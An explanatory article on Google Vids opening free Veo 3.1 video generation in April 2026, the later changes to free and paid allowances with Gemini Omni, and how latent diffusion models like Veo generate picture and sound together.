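# Free Veo 3.1 video generation in Google Vids

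## Google Vids, Veo and the change of April 2026

On 2 April 2026, Google began letting anyone with a personal Google account generate ten short video clips a month for free in Google Vids, its browser-based video editor. Vids generated the clips with Veo 3.1, a video model that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had released in October 2025. Google announced the change on its company blog, in a post that the trade site PPC Land attributes to David Nachum, the product manager in charge of Vids. Google has since added a newer family of models, Gemini Omni, to Vids, and by October 2026 it listed six free clips a month instead of ten.

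A prompt is a description, in ordinary language, of what the video should show. The model turns it into a clip, and the free clips ran for eight seconds, according to Li in *Google Vids adds AI avatars that you can customize & direct*. Vids uses 24 frames a second, so each clip contained 192 still pictures. A generation is one request that returns one clip, and the free allowance was ten generations a month. Trying again with a reworded prompt used another generation, so the allowance came to 80 seconds of footage a month only if no attempt failed.

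Veo 3.1 also produces native audio, meaning it generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture, so nobody has to record or dub them afterwards. Vids supplied its clips at 720p (1280 by 720 pixels). A 1080p frame (1920 by 1080) has 2.25 times as many pixels, and a 4K frame (3840 by 2160) has nine times as many, so a 720p clip looks softer on a large screen.

A personal account is one that no employer or school manages. Its owner can pay for Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra, consumer plans listed here from the lowest price and limits to the highest. Organisations instead buy editions of Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides. Vids started out as part of Workspace.

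### From workplace tool to free editor

A Vids project is a series of scenes, much like a slide deck. Google's *Add or move a scene in Vids* explains that each scene has its own canvas, where the user places video, pictures and text. A timeline along the bottom of the window shows the scenes in order, and each item has a track there that controls when it appears and for how long. Several people can edit a project at once, as in Docs. In late 2025, PPC Land reported limits of ten minutes of video and 50 video objects per project, and said people could watch finished videos on a phone but not edit them there.

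Google introduced Vids on 9 April 2024 as an app for making videos at work (Pappu, 2024, *5 Workspace announcements from Google Cloud Next '24*). That July it entered Workspace Labs, where Google tries out new features (Karan S, 2024, *Announcing Google Vids*). On 7 November Google released it to some paying Workspace customers, intending it for customer service, staff training, marketing and project teams (Google, 2024). Two weeks later *Now Available* (Behr, 2024) reported that most of these customers could open it at vids.new.

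Vids had AI features from the start, but at first they did not generate footage. Footage came from a camera, a screen recording or a library of stock media. The "Help me create" tool used Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to turn a prompt and a document into a draft storyboard with a script, background music and suggested stock clips. Other features read a script aloud in a synthetic voice or ran a teleprompter while the user recorded.

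That changed on 6 May 2025, when Google (2025) put Veo 2 into the editor. Customers on eligible Workspace plans could now type a prompt and get an eight-second clip at 720p, at no extra charge. On 9 June Google (2025) added Veo 3, which brought sound, and its list of eligible customers now included individual subscribers to Google AI Pro or Ultra, but not Google AI Plus. The list also covered the Business, Enterprise and Essentials editions of Workspace, nonprofit organisations, and schools that had bought a Gemini add-on. Google promised nonprofits and customers on the cheapest Business and Enterprise editions only temporary access, until the end of May 2026.

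Google gave non-paying users access to Vids in stages. On 27 August 2025 it opened the basic editor to consumers free of charge, but without AI, according to Google's *New gen AI features* (2025). In the same announcement, Google introduced a way for paying customers to turn a still image into a short video with Veo 3, though the feature was not initially available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. SiliconANGLE (2025) also described a free editor and an AI-powered one for subscribers.

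On 17 November 2025 Google made some of the AI features in Vids free. Anyone with a Gmail account could now use synthetic voiceovers, edit images with AI, and have Vids cut silences and filler words from a recording. PetaPixel's *Google Vids Makes Advanced Gemini Features Free for All Gmail Users* (2025) lists the same three features. Veo was not among them. According to Popular Science's *How to use Google Drive’s new free video editor*, published before the April change, individuals needed AI Pro, at $20 a month, or AI Ultra, at $250 a month, to generate clips in Vids.

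Vids had used Veo 3.1 for months before April 2026, although Android Authority's *Google is turning video creation into a one-click experience* (2026) described the integration as new. On 18 December 2025, Google (2025) switched the AI avatars in Vids, which are generated presenters who speak a script, to Veo 3.1. Those avatars were also limited to paying customers. In January 2026, the company named Vids among the products that would receive an update to the model. The change on 2 April gave people with free accounts access to a model that subscribers already had.

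### Veo from the first version to 3.1

Google announced the first Veo on 14 May 2024. *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX* (Iljic and Yim, 2024), published the same day, presented an experimental website for trying the model. According to Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, Veo produced 1080p video in a range of styles and could make videos longer than a minute. Few people could test these claims because Google admitted only selected creators from a waiting list.

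Veo 2 followed on 16 December 2024, only seven months after the first Veo (Meyer, 2024, *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora*). *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* (van den Oord and Roman, 2024) described more convincing physics and human movement, resolution up to 4K, and closer control through film terms, such as requests for an 18mm lens or a low tracking shot. The public did not get all of this, because the experimental site capped clips at eight seconds and 720p (ETCentric, 2024, *Veo 2 Is Unveiled Weeks After Google Debuted Veo in Preview*), the same limits Vids users would have the following spring.

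*Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025) announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Veo 3 was the first version to generate sound, including street noise, birdsong and conversation between characters. Among consumers, only Ultra subscribers in the United States had access on the first day. Pro subscribers soon received a trial of ten videos in the Gemini app, and at the end of May 9to5Google's *Gemini app ‘Pro’ users getting Veo 3 trial on Android & iOS* (2025) reported that the count did not reset. Ten months later, Google was giving users without a paid subscription ten videos a month with the later Veo 3.1 model.

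Veo 3.1 came out on 15 October 2025. It had richer audio than Veo 3, followed prompts more closely and produced better results from still images, according to *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025). Flow is Google's separate tool for AI filmmaking. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) described further controls for software developers. Developers could supply up to three reference images to keep a character or object looking the same from one shot to the next. They could also supply a first and a last frame, and the model would generate the movement between them. The model could also extend a clip from its final second, and repeated extensions could build a shot of a minute or more.

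The January 2026 update made it possible to generate vertical, phone-shaped video from reference images. According to Google's *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*, it also introduced upscaling, which enlarges a finished video to 1080p or 4K. The Tech Outlook's *Google releases improvements, native vertical outputs and more for Veo 3.1* lists Vids among the products that received the vertical format, but names only Flow and Google's two services for developers and businesses as offering the higher resolutions. In April, Vids users had the current model at the lowest of its three resolutions.

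### Making a clip

Suppose someone wants a video for a street party invitation, which is close to one of the uses Google suggested. The steps below follow Google's help page as of the end of April 2026.

The user types vids.new into a computer's browser, signs in and selects Veo 3.1 from the start menu, which opens a side panel in the editor. To generate a clip from text alone, they choose "Create from Scratch", pick landscape or portrait and write a prompt. Google recommends covering the subject, place, action, camera, lighting, dialogue, sounds and tone. The prompt controls the audio as well as the picture, and one of the sample prompts describes a dog driving a race car in Italy at sunset, with loud engine noise. The user then clicks "Generate", and the finished clip appears in the panel.

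To start from a photo, the user chooses "Animate an image", uploads a JPEG or PNG file and describes how things should move. Google advises against describing what the photo already shows, saying that the repetition confuses the model. If the photo does not fit a widescreen or vertical frame, Vids fills the gap with black bars.

The clip exists only in the side panel until the user clicks "Insert", which places it on the canvas and gives it its own track in the timeline. The user can then adjust its timing like that of any other item in the project, and might add the party's address as text, a voiceover and a second scene. If the clip is wrong, they can change the prompt and try again, or click "Recreate", which Zapier describes in its walkthrough, to run the same prompt for a different result. Vids keeps the history of prompts and clips only until the user closes the tab, so it is safer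 to insert a good clip promptly.

Each generation produces a single shot. A one-minute video made entirely of eight-second clips would need eight of them, which is most of a month's free allowance even if every clip succeeds on the first attempt. Google suggested modest uses for the free clips: an animated flyer, a quick promotion for a side business, or a greeting card. For anything longer, a free user would mostly combine generated shots with photos, recordings and stock footage, which Vids had let users edit together since 2024.

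### The other features of 2 April

Google released free clips alongside other features, many of them only for subscribers. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could now generate music from 30 seconds to three minutes long with Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro, Google's music models. PPC Land noted that Google did not specify in its announcement who owns these tracks or whether their makers may use them commercially. Pro and Ultra subscribers could also change an AI avatar's clothes and background, place it in a scene and have it handle an object from an uploaded picture, such as a product for sale, while its face and voice stayed the same. Li reported that the avatar features were coming to paid Workspace accounts in eight languages, but Google's notes on directing avatars restricted that feature to accounts that used English. Everyone, including free users, received a Chrome extension that records the screen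 and the user for up to 30 minutes, and a command that sends a finished video straight to YouTube, where it stays private until the user publishes it.

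## What Google's announcements and help pages say about the free allowance

Google announced in April 2026 that every personal account would get ten free video generations a month, from either a written prompt or a photo. The only other number it gave for video was for its most expensive plan. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, and holders of the equivalent Workspace licence, could now generate up to 1,000 Veo clips a month. Google's *Workspace Drop* (2026), a post for business customers dated 2 April, repeats the figure of 1,000 and calls the Workspace licence AI Ultra Access.

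Google said in its announcement that people who needed more than ten clips a month could upgrade, but it did not say how many clips the cheaper plans, AI Plus and AI Pro, included.

Google was imprecise about who qualified. It first wrote that "anyone with a Google account" could generate clips, then a few lines later gave the ten generations to personal accounts. The narrower wording is accurate. The Vids features available to a work or school account depend on the edition the organisation has bought, and an administrator can switch off the generative ones. According to Google's help page on Gemini features in Vids, the opening screen does not show options that an account cannot use. An employee who saw no video generator in a work account might still have found one after signing in with a personal Gmail address.

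Google has also given two dates for the arrival of Veo 3.1. In a July 2026 post, Google wrote that it had rolled the model out to all users in February, two months before the free offer. The timeline in PPC Land's *google vids gains gemini omni editing and avatars for paid users only* has Veo 3.1 reaching all Vids users in February and free generation starting on 2 April. Most likely, the February change gave a new model to people who could already generate clips, and the April change removed the need to pay. Popular Science's earlier advice that individuals needed AI Pro or Ultra fits this account.

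### Length, resolution and sound in April

Google's April announcement gave neither clip length nor resolution. The usual figures, eight seconds and 720p, come from other publications. Li reported the eight seconds. Wideframe's *What Changed in Google Vids*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives both figures and adds that users could choose landscape or portrait. A vendor's blog is weak evidence by itself, but the figures match those Google gave for Veo 2 in Vids in May 2025. Those earlier figures were for an older model and paying users. Google probably kept the same format when it changed the model, and the total of 80 free seconds a month assumes that clips are still eight seconds long.

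Google offered Veo 3.1's 4K output in other products, but not in Vids. Each frame of a free Vids clip had 921,600 pixels, one ninth of the 8,294,400 in a 4K frame, so enlarging a clip to fill a 4K screen would have required software to estimate the missing pixels.

Free clips almost certainly had sound, because Veo clips in Vids had come with it since June 2025 and Google's April instructions covered dialogue and sounds. The announcement left this unclear because it mentioned audio only in connection with the music generator for subscribers. Free users could also ask Veo for music within a clip, but the music would stop when the clip ended.

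### Age and country

Neither the April announcement nor the help page on availability gives a minimum age for generating clips. An age limit may still apply through the account or other terms, so it is unclear from these two pages whether a 15-year-old with a personal account could use the offer.

Google was more definite about geography by late October, when its help page listed the Gemini features in Vids as available in every country and region where Google offers Workspace accounts, though many worked only in English. A European restriction on animating still photos dated from August 2025. Google had probably lifted it by April, when it offered photo input to everyone and mentioned no exception, but the announcement doesn't confirm this, so the restriction may still have affected free users.

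The explicit age and location limits that Google published in 2026 applied to features that work with real footage or real faces. Google released those features in July, only to paying customers.

### Longer clips in June, a newer model for subscribers in July

On 17 June Google (2026) began letting all Vids users, including those with free personal accounts, extend existing Veo clips and start several generations at once. Extending a clip continues the scene with the same characters.

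Extension addressed a weakness of the free offer, which is that ten separate eight-second shots are hard to join into a story if the main character's face changes between them. Google did not say in the announcement whether an extension counted toward the ten monthly generations. If it did, a free user could now use the allowance for one long scene instead of ten short ones, but had no more attempts than before. Running generations in parallel saves waiting time but doesn't add to the allowance, because a user who tries four versions of a prompt at once still makes four requests.

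Google opened its AI avatars to free accounts at around the same time. In its Workspace updates feed, it announced that the number of ready-made avatars had grown from 23 to 53, in photorealistic, cartoon and graphic-novel styles, and that they could speak 24 languages. The same entry described custom avatars, which users design themselves and direct to walk, talk or handle objects in a generated clip. Google listed everyone with a personal account as eligible for the update, but by late October its help page restricted personal accounts to the ready-made avatars. Either Google had removed custom avatars from free accounts by then, or the eligibility list covered the update as a whole and free users never received custom avatars.

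Until July, free users and subscribers had the same video model and differed mainly in how much they could generate. That ended on 16 July, when Google brought Gemini Omni to Vids. Omni is a family of models, launched in May 2026, that generates and edits video from mixed inputs such as text, pictures and existing footage. In *Generate higher quality AI video clips and edit any video* (2026), Google promised more legible text in the picture, more convincing physics and greater realism. Users could also change a video by typing an instruction. Google's examples were correcting the colours, redrawing the scene as anime and removing a New York siren from the soundtrack.

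Among consumers, only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers received Omni at that point. Free users and AI Plus subscribers had only Veo. At launch, people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas and Illinois could not use Omni to edit videos that weren't AI-generated. Personal avatars, which reproduce the user's face and voice, were for adults only, worked only in English, and were unavailable in the same European countries.

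In one of its few remarks about how much people used Vids, Google also wrote in the July post that users had made "millions of videos" in the editor over the past year. That total covers the whole product, in which people also record their screens, cut camera footage and convert slides, and Google did not separate free accounts from paid ones. The announcements and help pages state what a free user could make, but not how many people made a clip or how many used all ten.

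### Free access to Omni and a smaller number of clips

Free users waited about ten weeks for the newer model. On 23 September, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids* that anyone with a personal or Workspace account could generate 1080p clips with Gemini Omni 1.1 for free. McNeal calls the model both Flash and Flash-Lite, so it is unclear which version free users received. McNeal noted that Google had not mentioned any limit for free users and had only pointed people who wanted more to its paid plans.

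The new frames had more than twice as many pixels as April's, though the improvement in detail may have been smaller. According to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*, Omni 1.1 reaches 1080p and 4K by upscaling. If Vids used the same process, the model still generated the picture at a lower resolution and Google enlarged it afterwards. TechRepublic also reported that each generated clip lasts three to ten seconds, which made the longest clip two seconds longer than before.

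By late October, Google's help page listed a limit of six clips a month for personal accounts, including avatar videos. At ten seconds each, six clips come to 60 seconds of footage, compared with 80 in April. According to the page, personal accounts might also face some restrictions on editing video with AI.

Other features shared a separate allowance of 50 credits a month. A voiceover or an image edit used one credit, and a draft storyboard or a converted slide deck used five. A free user could therefore make, for example, two storyboards, 20 voiceovers and 20 image edits a month. Unused credits expired at the end of the month. Google said the limits and the features covered were "subject to change".

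The terms changed within two weeks. On 5 November Google released Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, presented as generating 15 seconds of video in one piece, without extensions. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported that users could choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15, and that Vids would offer the 15-second clips at no additional cost. Oberoi could not tell whether free Vids users would get the model's other improvements, and did not say how many videos they could make each month. Two days later, GadgetBond's *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash to Google Vids* (2026) reported a free allowance of three videos a month, each up to 15 seconds long.

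| Date in 2026 | Model | Free clips a month | Longest clip | Resolution | Total footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Veo 3.1 | 10 | 8 seconds (press reports) | 720p (press reports) | 80 seconds |
| 23 September | Omni 1.1 | Not stated | 10 seconds (the model's limit) | 1080p | Unknown |
| Late October | Not named; Omni 1.1 since September | 6, shared with avatars | 10 seconds (the model's limit) | 1080p, as of September | 60 seconds |
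| 5–7 November | Omni 1.2 Flash | 3 (press report) | 15 seconds | Not stated | 45 seconds |

The totals apply only if every attempt succeeds, the user always picks the longest clip and, for October, none of the six is used for an avatar. They exclude extensions.

The figures of six clips and three clips may both be right, because they describe different dates. Google's help page is good evidence for six in late October, before Omni 1.2 came out. The figure of three for November comes from GadgetBond's report, and the help page is too old to confirm it. If both are right, Google went from six 10-second clips a month to three 15-second clips, and the total fell from 60 seconds to 45, which is 44% less than in April. But if free users kept six clips and could make each one 15 seconds long, they had 90 seconds a month, more than the original offer in April.

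The number of attempts matters as well as the total length. If half of all generations were unusable, a rate chosen only for illustration, a user with ten attempts would have about a one in 1,000 chance of ending the month without a usable clip, while a user with three would have a one in eight chance. Making shorter clips does not stretch an allowance counted in clips, since a three-second test uses as much of it as a full 15-second scene.

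It is also unclear whether a free user can still choose Veo 3.1. In April, the start menu listed the model by name. By September, according to McNeal, users reached the generator by selecting "Create AI videos", and Google's October table of limits named no model. Google may have kept Veo as an alternative inside the editor, or replaced it for everyone. Either way, a free clip made in Vids after 23 September is not necessarily a Veo 3.1 clip, and judgements about one model's quality do not necessarily apply to the other.

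The latest addition came on 17 November, when Google (2026) made personal avatars free. A user supplies a selfie and a voice recording, and the avatar can then narrate videos in that person's likeness. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* that Google had announced free custom avatars at the beginning of the month and postponed them a day later without giving a reason or a new date. A Google announcement therefore does not prove that users had a feature that day. At launch, Google tied each avatar to the user's account and allowed only the account holder's likeness. McNeal did not report whether the age and country limits of July still applied, or whether videos with a personal avatar counted towards the free clips.

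### Paid plans: from clips to seconds

Google also changed how it measured the paid allowances. In April it counted Ultra's allowance in clips. On its October help page, it measured the AI Pro and Ultra allowances in seconds of video and kept counting clips only for the smallest allowances. By then Google also listed two versions of Ultra, called 5x and 20x.

| Plan, late October 2026 | Video a month | Equivalent in ten-second clips | AI avatars a month |
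|---|---|---|---|
| Free personal account | 6 clips | 6 | Included in the 6 clips |
| AI Plus | 6 clips | 6 | Included in the 6 clips |
| AI Pro | 500 seconds | 50 | 25 |
| AI Ultra 5x | 2,500 seconds | 250 | 125 |
| AI Ultra 20x | 10,000 seconds | 1,000 | 500 |

The Ultra plans' names match their allowances, which are five and 20 times those of AI Pro for both video and avatars. The larger plan's 10,000 seconds equals 1,000 ten-second clips, so Google may have converted April's 1,000 clips to seconds using the new model's maximum clip length. That gave users a quarter more footage than in April, when 1,000 eight-second clips came to 8,000 seconds. The 5x plan's 2,500 seconds, enough for 312 clips of the old length, was much less than Ultra had allowed in April.

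Counting the allowance in seconds favours people who experiment with short clips. A Pro subscriber with 500 seconds a month could make 166 three-second test clips. Longer clips use up the allowance faster, so the same 500 seconds covers 50 ten-second clips but only 33 fifteen-second clips.

In the October table, AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, matched a free account in every row for Vids, including the 50 credits and the lack of music generation. Google's April advice to upgrade for more clips therefore applied only to Pro and Ultra by October. Subscribers to Workspace Individual, an edition for one person, got the same six clips as free users.

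Larger organisations had more video, with Business Standard and Business Plus giving each user 500 seconds, as much as AI Pro. An add-on called AI Expanded Access raised that to 2,000. Google had promised AI features to nonprofits and customers on Business Starter and Enterprise Starter only until May, but they still had them in October, with 200 seconds of video and ten avatars a month for each user. Workspace Frontline and two of the school editions, Education Fundamentals and Education Standard, had no Gemini features in Vids.

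## What technical documents say about how Veo 3.1 makes a clip

Veo 3.1 starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a video with sound remains. This technique, called latent diffusion, works on a compressed version of the clip, which the model turns into pixels and sound at the end. Google explained the process for Veo 3, the previous version, in a short technical report, *Veo*, and a short summary for developers, *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025).

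Veo 3.1 has no model card of its own. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Veo 3 and one for Veo 3.1 Lite, a reduced version for developers. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) describes Lite as based on Veo 3 and refers readers to the older card for its architecture, training data and hardware. The standard Veo 3.1 very probably shares Veo 3's design.

Google's two publications on Veo 3 don't give the model's size, compression factor, or training formula. Other companies have published such details for their own systems. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the software company Lightricks, and *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Alibaba. Both models generate sound and picture together, as Veo 3 does. They show how such a model can work, but Veo may differ from them in any detail.

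### Compressing the picture and the sound

An eight-second clip at 720p contains about 531 million values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Veo's denoising network is a transformer, which in its basic form compares every element of its input with every other. If each pixel were an element, one pass through the clip would take about 31 quadrillion comparisons.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed avoiding this problem for still images by running the diffusion inside an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Developers train the two together until the rebuilt picture closely matches the original.

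Veo 3 uses separate autoencoders for video and audio. The video latents have positions in space and time, while the audio latents have positions only in time.

For an idea of the scale, take the compression factor of an open model. *LTX-Video* (2025), which describes the forerunner of LTX-2, gives a factor of 192. Its encoder takes a block 32 pixels wide, 32 pixels high and eight frames long, and replaces it with one token, which is a list of 128 numbers. The block held 8,192 pixels, or 24,576 colour values, and 24,576 divided by 128 is 192. This is what happens to a clip the size of a free one from April:

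| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 8 × 24 | 192 |
| Pixels | 192 × 1,280 × 720 | 176,947,200 |
| Raw colour values | 176,947,200 × 3 | 530,841,600 |
| Tokens | 176,947,200 ÷ 8,192 | 21,600 |
| Numbers in the latents | 21,600 × 128 | 2,764,800 |

The count is approximate, because 720 does not divide evenly by 32 and a real system would have to pad or crop the frame. Even with 21,600 tokens, the transformer has about 467 million pairs to compare, and a clip twice as long has four times as many.

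Compressing video this much loses some detail. *TurboVSR* (2025), a paper on enlarging video, compared clips rebuilt by this autoencoder with clips from one that compresses less, and found only a slight loss, in details that are hard to see. To compensate for the loss, LTX-Video's decoder carries out the last step of noise removal while it converts the latents into pixels.

Sound takes up much less room than the picture. In LTX-2, HaCohen and colleagues first convert the audio into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each band of pitch is over time. The encoder then produces one token of 128 numbers for each twenty-fifth of a second. Eight seconds of stereo sound become 200 tokens, or 25,600 numbers, and the picture needs 108 times as many. They accordingly gave the network 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for video and five billion for audio.

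LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds on an Nvidia H100 chip to complete one step of noise removal on a 121-frame clip at 720p. Wan 2.2-14B, an open model that produces no sound, took 22.30 seconds. HaCohen and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and they attribute LTX-2's lead, which widens at higher resolutions, to their compact latents.

### Learning to remove noise

Suppose the training material includes a captioned clip of a dog barking. The encoders turn its picture and sound into latents. The training program then mixes in random numbers, called noise, sometimes only a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the dog remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts how to get from the mixture back to the original latents. The program measures the error, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with another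 clip and another amount of noise.

Zhu and colleagues give the formulas for DreamX-Creator. The first one mixes the clean latents with noise:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

The second is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_v}{N_v d_v}\sum_{j=1}^{N_v}\left\|\hat u_{v,j}-(\epsilon_{v,j}-z_{0,v,j})\right\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_a}{N_a d_a}\sum_{j=1}^{N_a}\left\|\hat u_{a,j}-(\epsilon_{a,j}-z_{0,a,j})\right\|^2$$

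The symbols have these meanings:

- $z_0$ is the clean latent, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution.
- $\sigma$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and $z_\sigma$ is the mixture at that level.
- $\hat u$ is the network's prediction. The right answer is $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction that leads from the clean latent to the noise.
- The subscripts $v$ and $a$ stand for video and audio, and $j$ counts the tokens.
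- $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is how many numbers each token holds, so dividing by both gives an average error per number.
- $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_a$ set how much errors in the picture and in the sound matter.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the total error.

For example, one number in the latents might have a clean value of 2, noise of −1 and a noise level of 0.25. The mixture is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the correct prediction is the noise minus the clean value, −1 − 2 = −3. If the network predicts −3, subtracting 0.25 × (−3) from 1.25 recovers the clean value of 2.

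The Alibaba team gave picture and sound equal weights of 0.5 at first, then lowered the weight for sound to 0.1 in the last stage of this training. Their method is a variant called flow matching. Google wrote only that training teaches Veo's network to remove noise from noisy latents, which also fits older methods where the network predicts the noise. The choice makes only a limited difference, because the mixture, the noise level and $\hat u$ are enough to calculate both the clean latent, $z_\sigma - \sigma\hat u$, and the noise, $z_\sigma + (1-\sigma)\hat u$.

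### From the prompt to a finished clip

To generate a new clip, the model begins with noise alone, at $\sigma = 1$. The network makes its prediction, and the program moves the latents a small distance in the opposite direction, to a slightly lower noise level $\sigma'$:

$$z_{\sigma'} = z_\sigma - (\sigma - \sigma')\,\hat u$$

It repeats this until the noise level reaches zero. A single jump from pure noise would produce a blur, because many different clips fit any prompt and a network trained on squared error predicts something close to their average. After a few small steps, some of those clips no longer fit the partly denoised result, so the predictions become sharper. Google confirms that Veo 3 works in repeated steps from random noise, but does not say how many.

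Different starting noise leads to a different clip, which is why clicking "Recreate" in Vids can give a new result for the same prompt. Developers can supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draw, but this makes results only slightly more repeatable, according to Google's developer guide *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*.

The prompt influences every step. A language model converts the text into lists of numbers, which the denoising network takes in through cross-attention, so that each token of the clip can use the words relevant to it. LTX-2 uses Gemma 3, Google's open language model, in its 12-billion-parameter version. HaCohen and colleagues combine the output of all its layers because, they argue, the early layers hold more information about how words sound and the later ones more about meaning. They found good text processing especially important for clear speech. Google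 does not name Veo 3's text model in its report.

Many diffusion systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called guidance. LTX-2 does so separately for the text and for the link between picture and sound:

$$\hat M = M(x,t,m) + s_t\,[M(x,t,m)-M(x,\varnothing,m)] + s_m\,[M(x,t,m)-M(x,t,\varnothing)]$$

Here $M$ is the network's prediction, $x$ the noisy latents of the picture or the sound, $t$ the prompt, and $m$ the information from the other medium. The symbol $\varnothing$ means the program leaves that input out, and $s_t$ and $s_m$ set the strength of each effect. If the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, the prompt accounts for a difference of 0.1. With $s_t$ at 3, the formula adds three times that difference to 0.5, which gives 0.8 before the last term. The designers set $s_t$ to 3 for the picture and 7 for the sound, so the prompt affects the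 sound more strongly. They set $s_m$ to 3 for both.

When the noise is gone, the video decoder turns the video latents into frames. In LTX-2, the audio decoder produces a spectrogram, which another network converts into stereo sound at 24,000 samples a second. Google tells developers that a Veo clip takes between 11 seconds and six minutes, with the longest waits at busy times.

### Why sound and picture come from one process

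Veo 2 made silent clips. Veo 3 generates picture and sound by removing noise from both together. Many research systems instead add sound with a second model that takes the finished video as input.

HaCohen and colleagues argue that a two-stage system is at a disadvantage whichever medium it generates first, because sound and picture affect each other. Speech largely determines how lips move. A speaker closes and then opens the lips to say "ba", so if the picture is already finished, the sound model must produce words that fit lip movements it cannot change. But the setting determines how the speech should echo, and a sound model that runs first has no information about whether the speaker is in a tiled bathroom or a field. A model that generates sound and picture together can adjust either one to fit the other while both are still partly noise.

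In LTX-2, the video and audio streams exchange information in every block of the network. It uses only positions in time for this exchange, so a sound three seconds into the clip connects most readily with what is visible at three seconds, wherever it is in the frame. In maps published by HaCohen and colleagues, these connections follow a moving vehicle, shift from one speaker to another during a conversation, and concentrate on the lips in a close-up.

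In DreamX-Creator, by contrast, the streams run separately through the first half of the network and connect only in the second. Zhu and colleagues also vary the noise during training. For some examples, typically speech, they add more noise to the picture than to the sound, so the network must infer the mouth movements from the voice. For others, such as a hammer blow or footsteps, they can do the reverse, so the network must infer the sound from the movement. In a third mode, they add equal noise to both.

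The case for joint generation is plausible, but HaCohen and colleagues did not test it directly. They report that stronger guidance between the streams improved timing, but they give no figures and do not compare LTX-2 with an otherwise identical two-stage system. Joint training does not guarantee good timing. Zhu and colleagues point out that the noise-removal objective does not directly measure synchronisation, so they added a further round of training that rewarded it. An automatic measure of mistiming fell from 0.190 to 0.135, but the error rate for spoken words rose from 11.1% to 12.3%. LTX-2 also sometimes gives a line to the wrong character when several people speak.

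Google has said that Veo 3 generates video and audio jointly, but not how the two streams connect. Better lip movement in Veo could also come from its training data or its size.

### Starting from images and extending clips

When a Vids user animates a photo, Veo uses the photo as the first frame and generates what follows. The photo sets the subject, colours and layout, so the prompt mainly needs to describe movement and sound, which fits Google's advice not to describe what the photo shows. Google's developer guide includes an example that also fixes the last frame. The clip starts with a ghostly woman on a swing and ends with the swing empty, and Veo generates her disappearance.

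Reference images, by contrast, don't have to appear as frames in the clip. Google's example combines separate pictures of a woman, a feathered dress and heart-shaped sunglasses into a clip of her walking through a lagoon. Clips made from reference images must be eight seconds long, while other Veo 3.1 clips can be four, six or eight seconds. When a developer starts from any kind of image, the only available setting for people allows adults but not children.

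Each extension picks up from the clip's last second and adds seven more. Developers can extend a clip up to 20 times, so an eight-second clip can grow to 148 seconds (8 + 20 × 7). Google warns that a voice does not carry over well unless it is audible in that last second. The face of a character who has already left the picture probably doesn't carry over well either, since the model would have to recreate it from the prompt. Errors can also build up over time, and HaCohen and colleagues found that LTX-2 begins to lose coherence and synchronisation beyond about 20 seconds.

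These rules apply to the API, through which developers pay to use the model in their own software, and Vids may have different ones. They still help show whether Vids used the standard Veo 3.1, the quicker Fast version or Lite. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* dates the release of Lite to 2 April 2026, the day of the free offer. But Google had put Veo 3.1 into Vids in February, and in June it let all Vids users extend clips, which Lite cannot do, so Vids probably did not rely on Lite alone.

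### Which resolutions Veo generates and which it upscales

The evidence suggests that Veo 3.1 generates video at 720p and that the 1080p and 4K versions are enlarged from it, but Google's statements conflict. In January 2026, Google attributed both higher resolutions to upscaling. On the same day, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, 2026) credited "enhancement techniques" for clearer 1080p and new 4K output. But the developer guide states that Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" all three sizes.

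"Directly" may mean only that a developer receives the larger file from a single request. The limits in the guide suggest a separate enlarging stage, because 1080p and 4K are available only for eight-second clips and clips can be extended only at 720p. But the limits could also exist because generating large frames from the start would take a lot of computation.

The evidence for upscaling is strongest for 4K. PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* (2026) reported that the model's own output stopped at 1080p and was upscaled to 4K. If so, Veo can generate 1080p itself. It could already do so before January, when Google promised an "improved" 1080p, so the update may have replaced an older method or added a stage to it. Google's publications are also inconsistent about Fast, which can produce 4K according to the guide for developers but only up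 to 1080p according to Google Cloud.

The model might enlarge even 720p clips internally. LTX-2 first generates frames of about half a million pixels, a little over half of what 720p needs. A separate network then enlarges the latents, and the main model adds detail in overlapping tiles, which the program blends together. Unlike ordinary resizing, this process creates new texture, such as skin pores, that can look convincing without being accurate.

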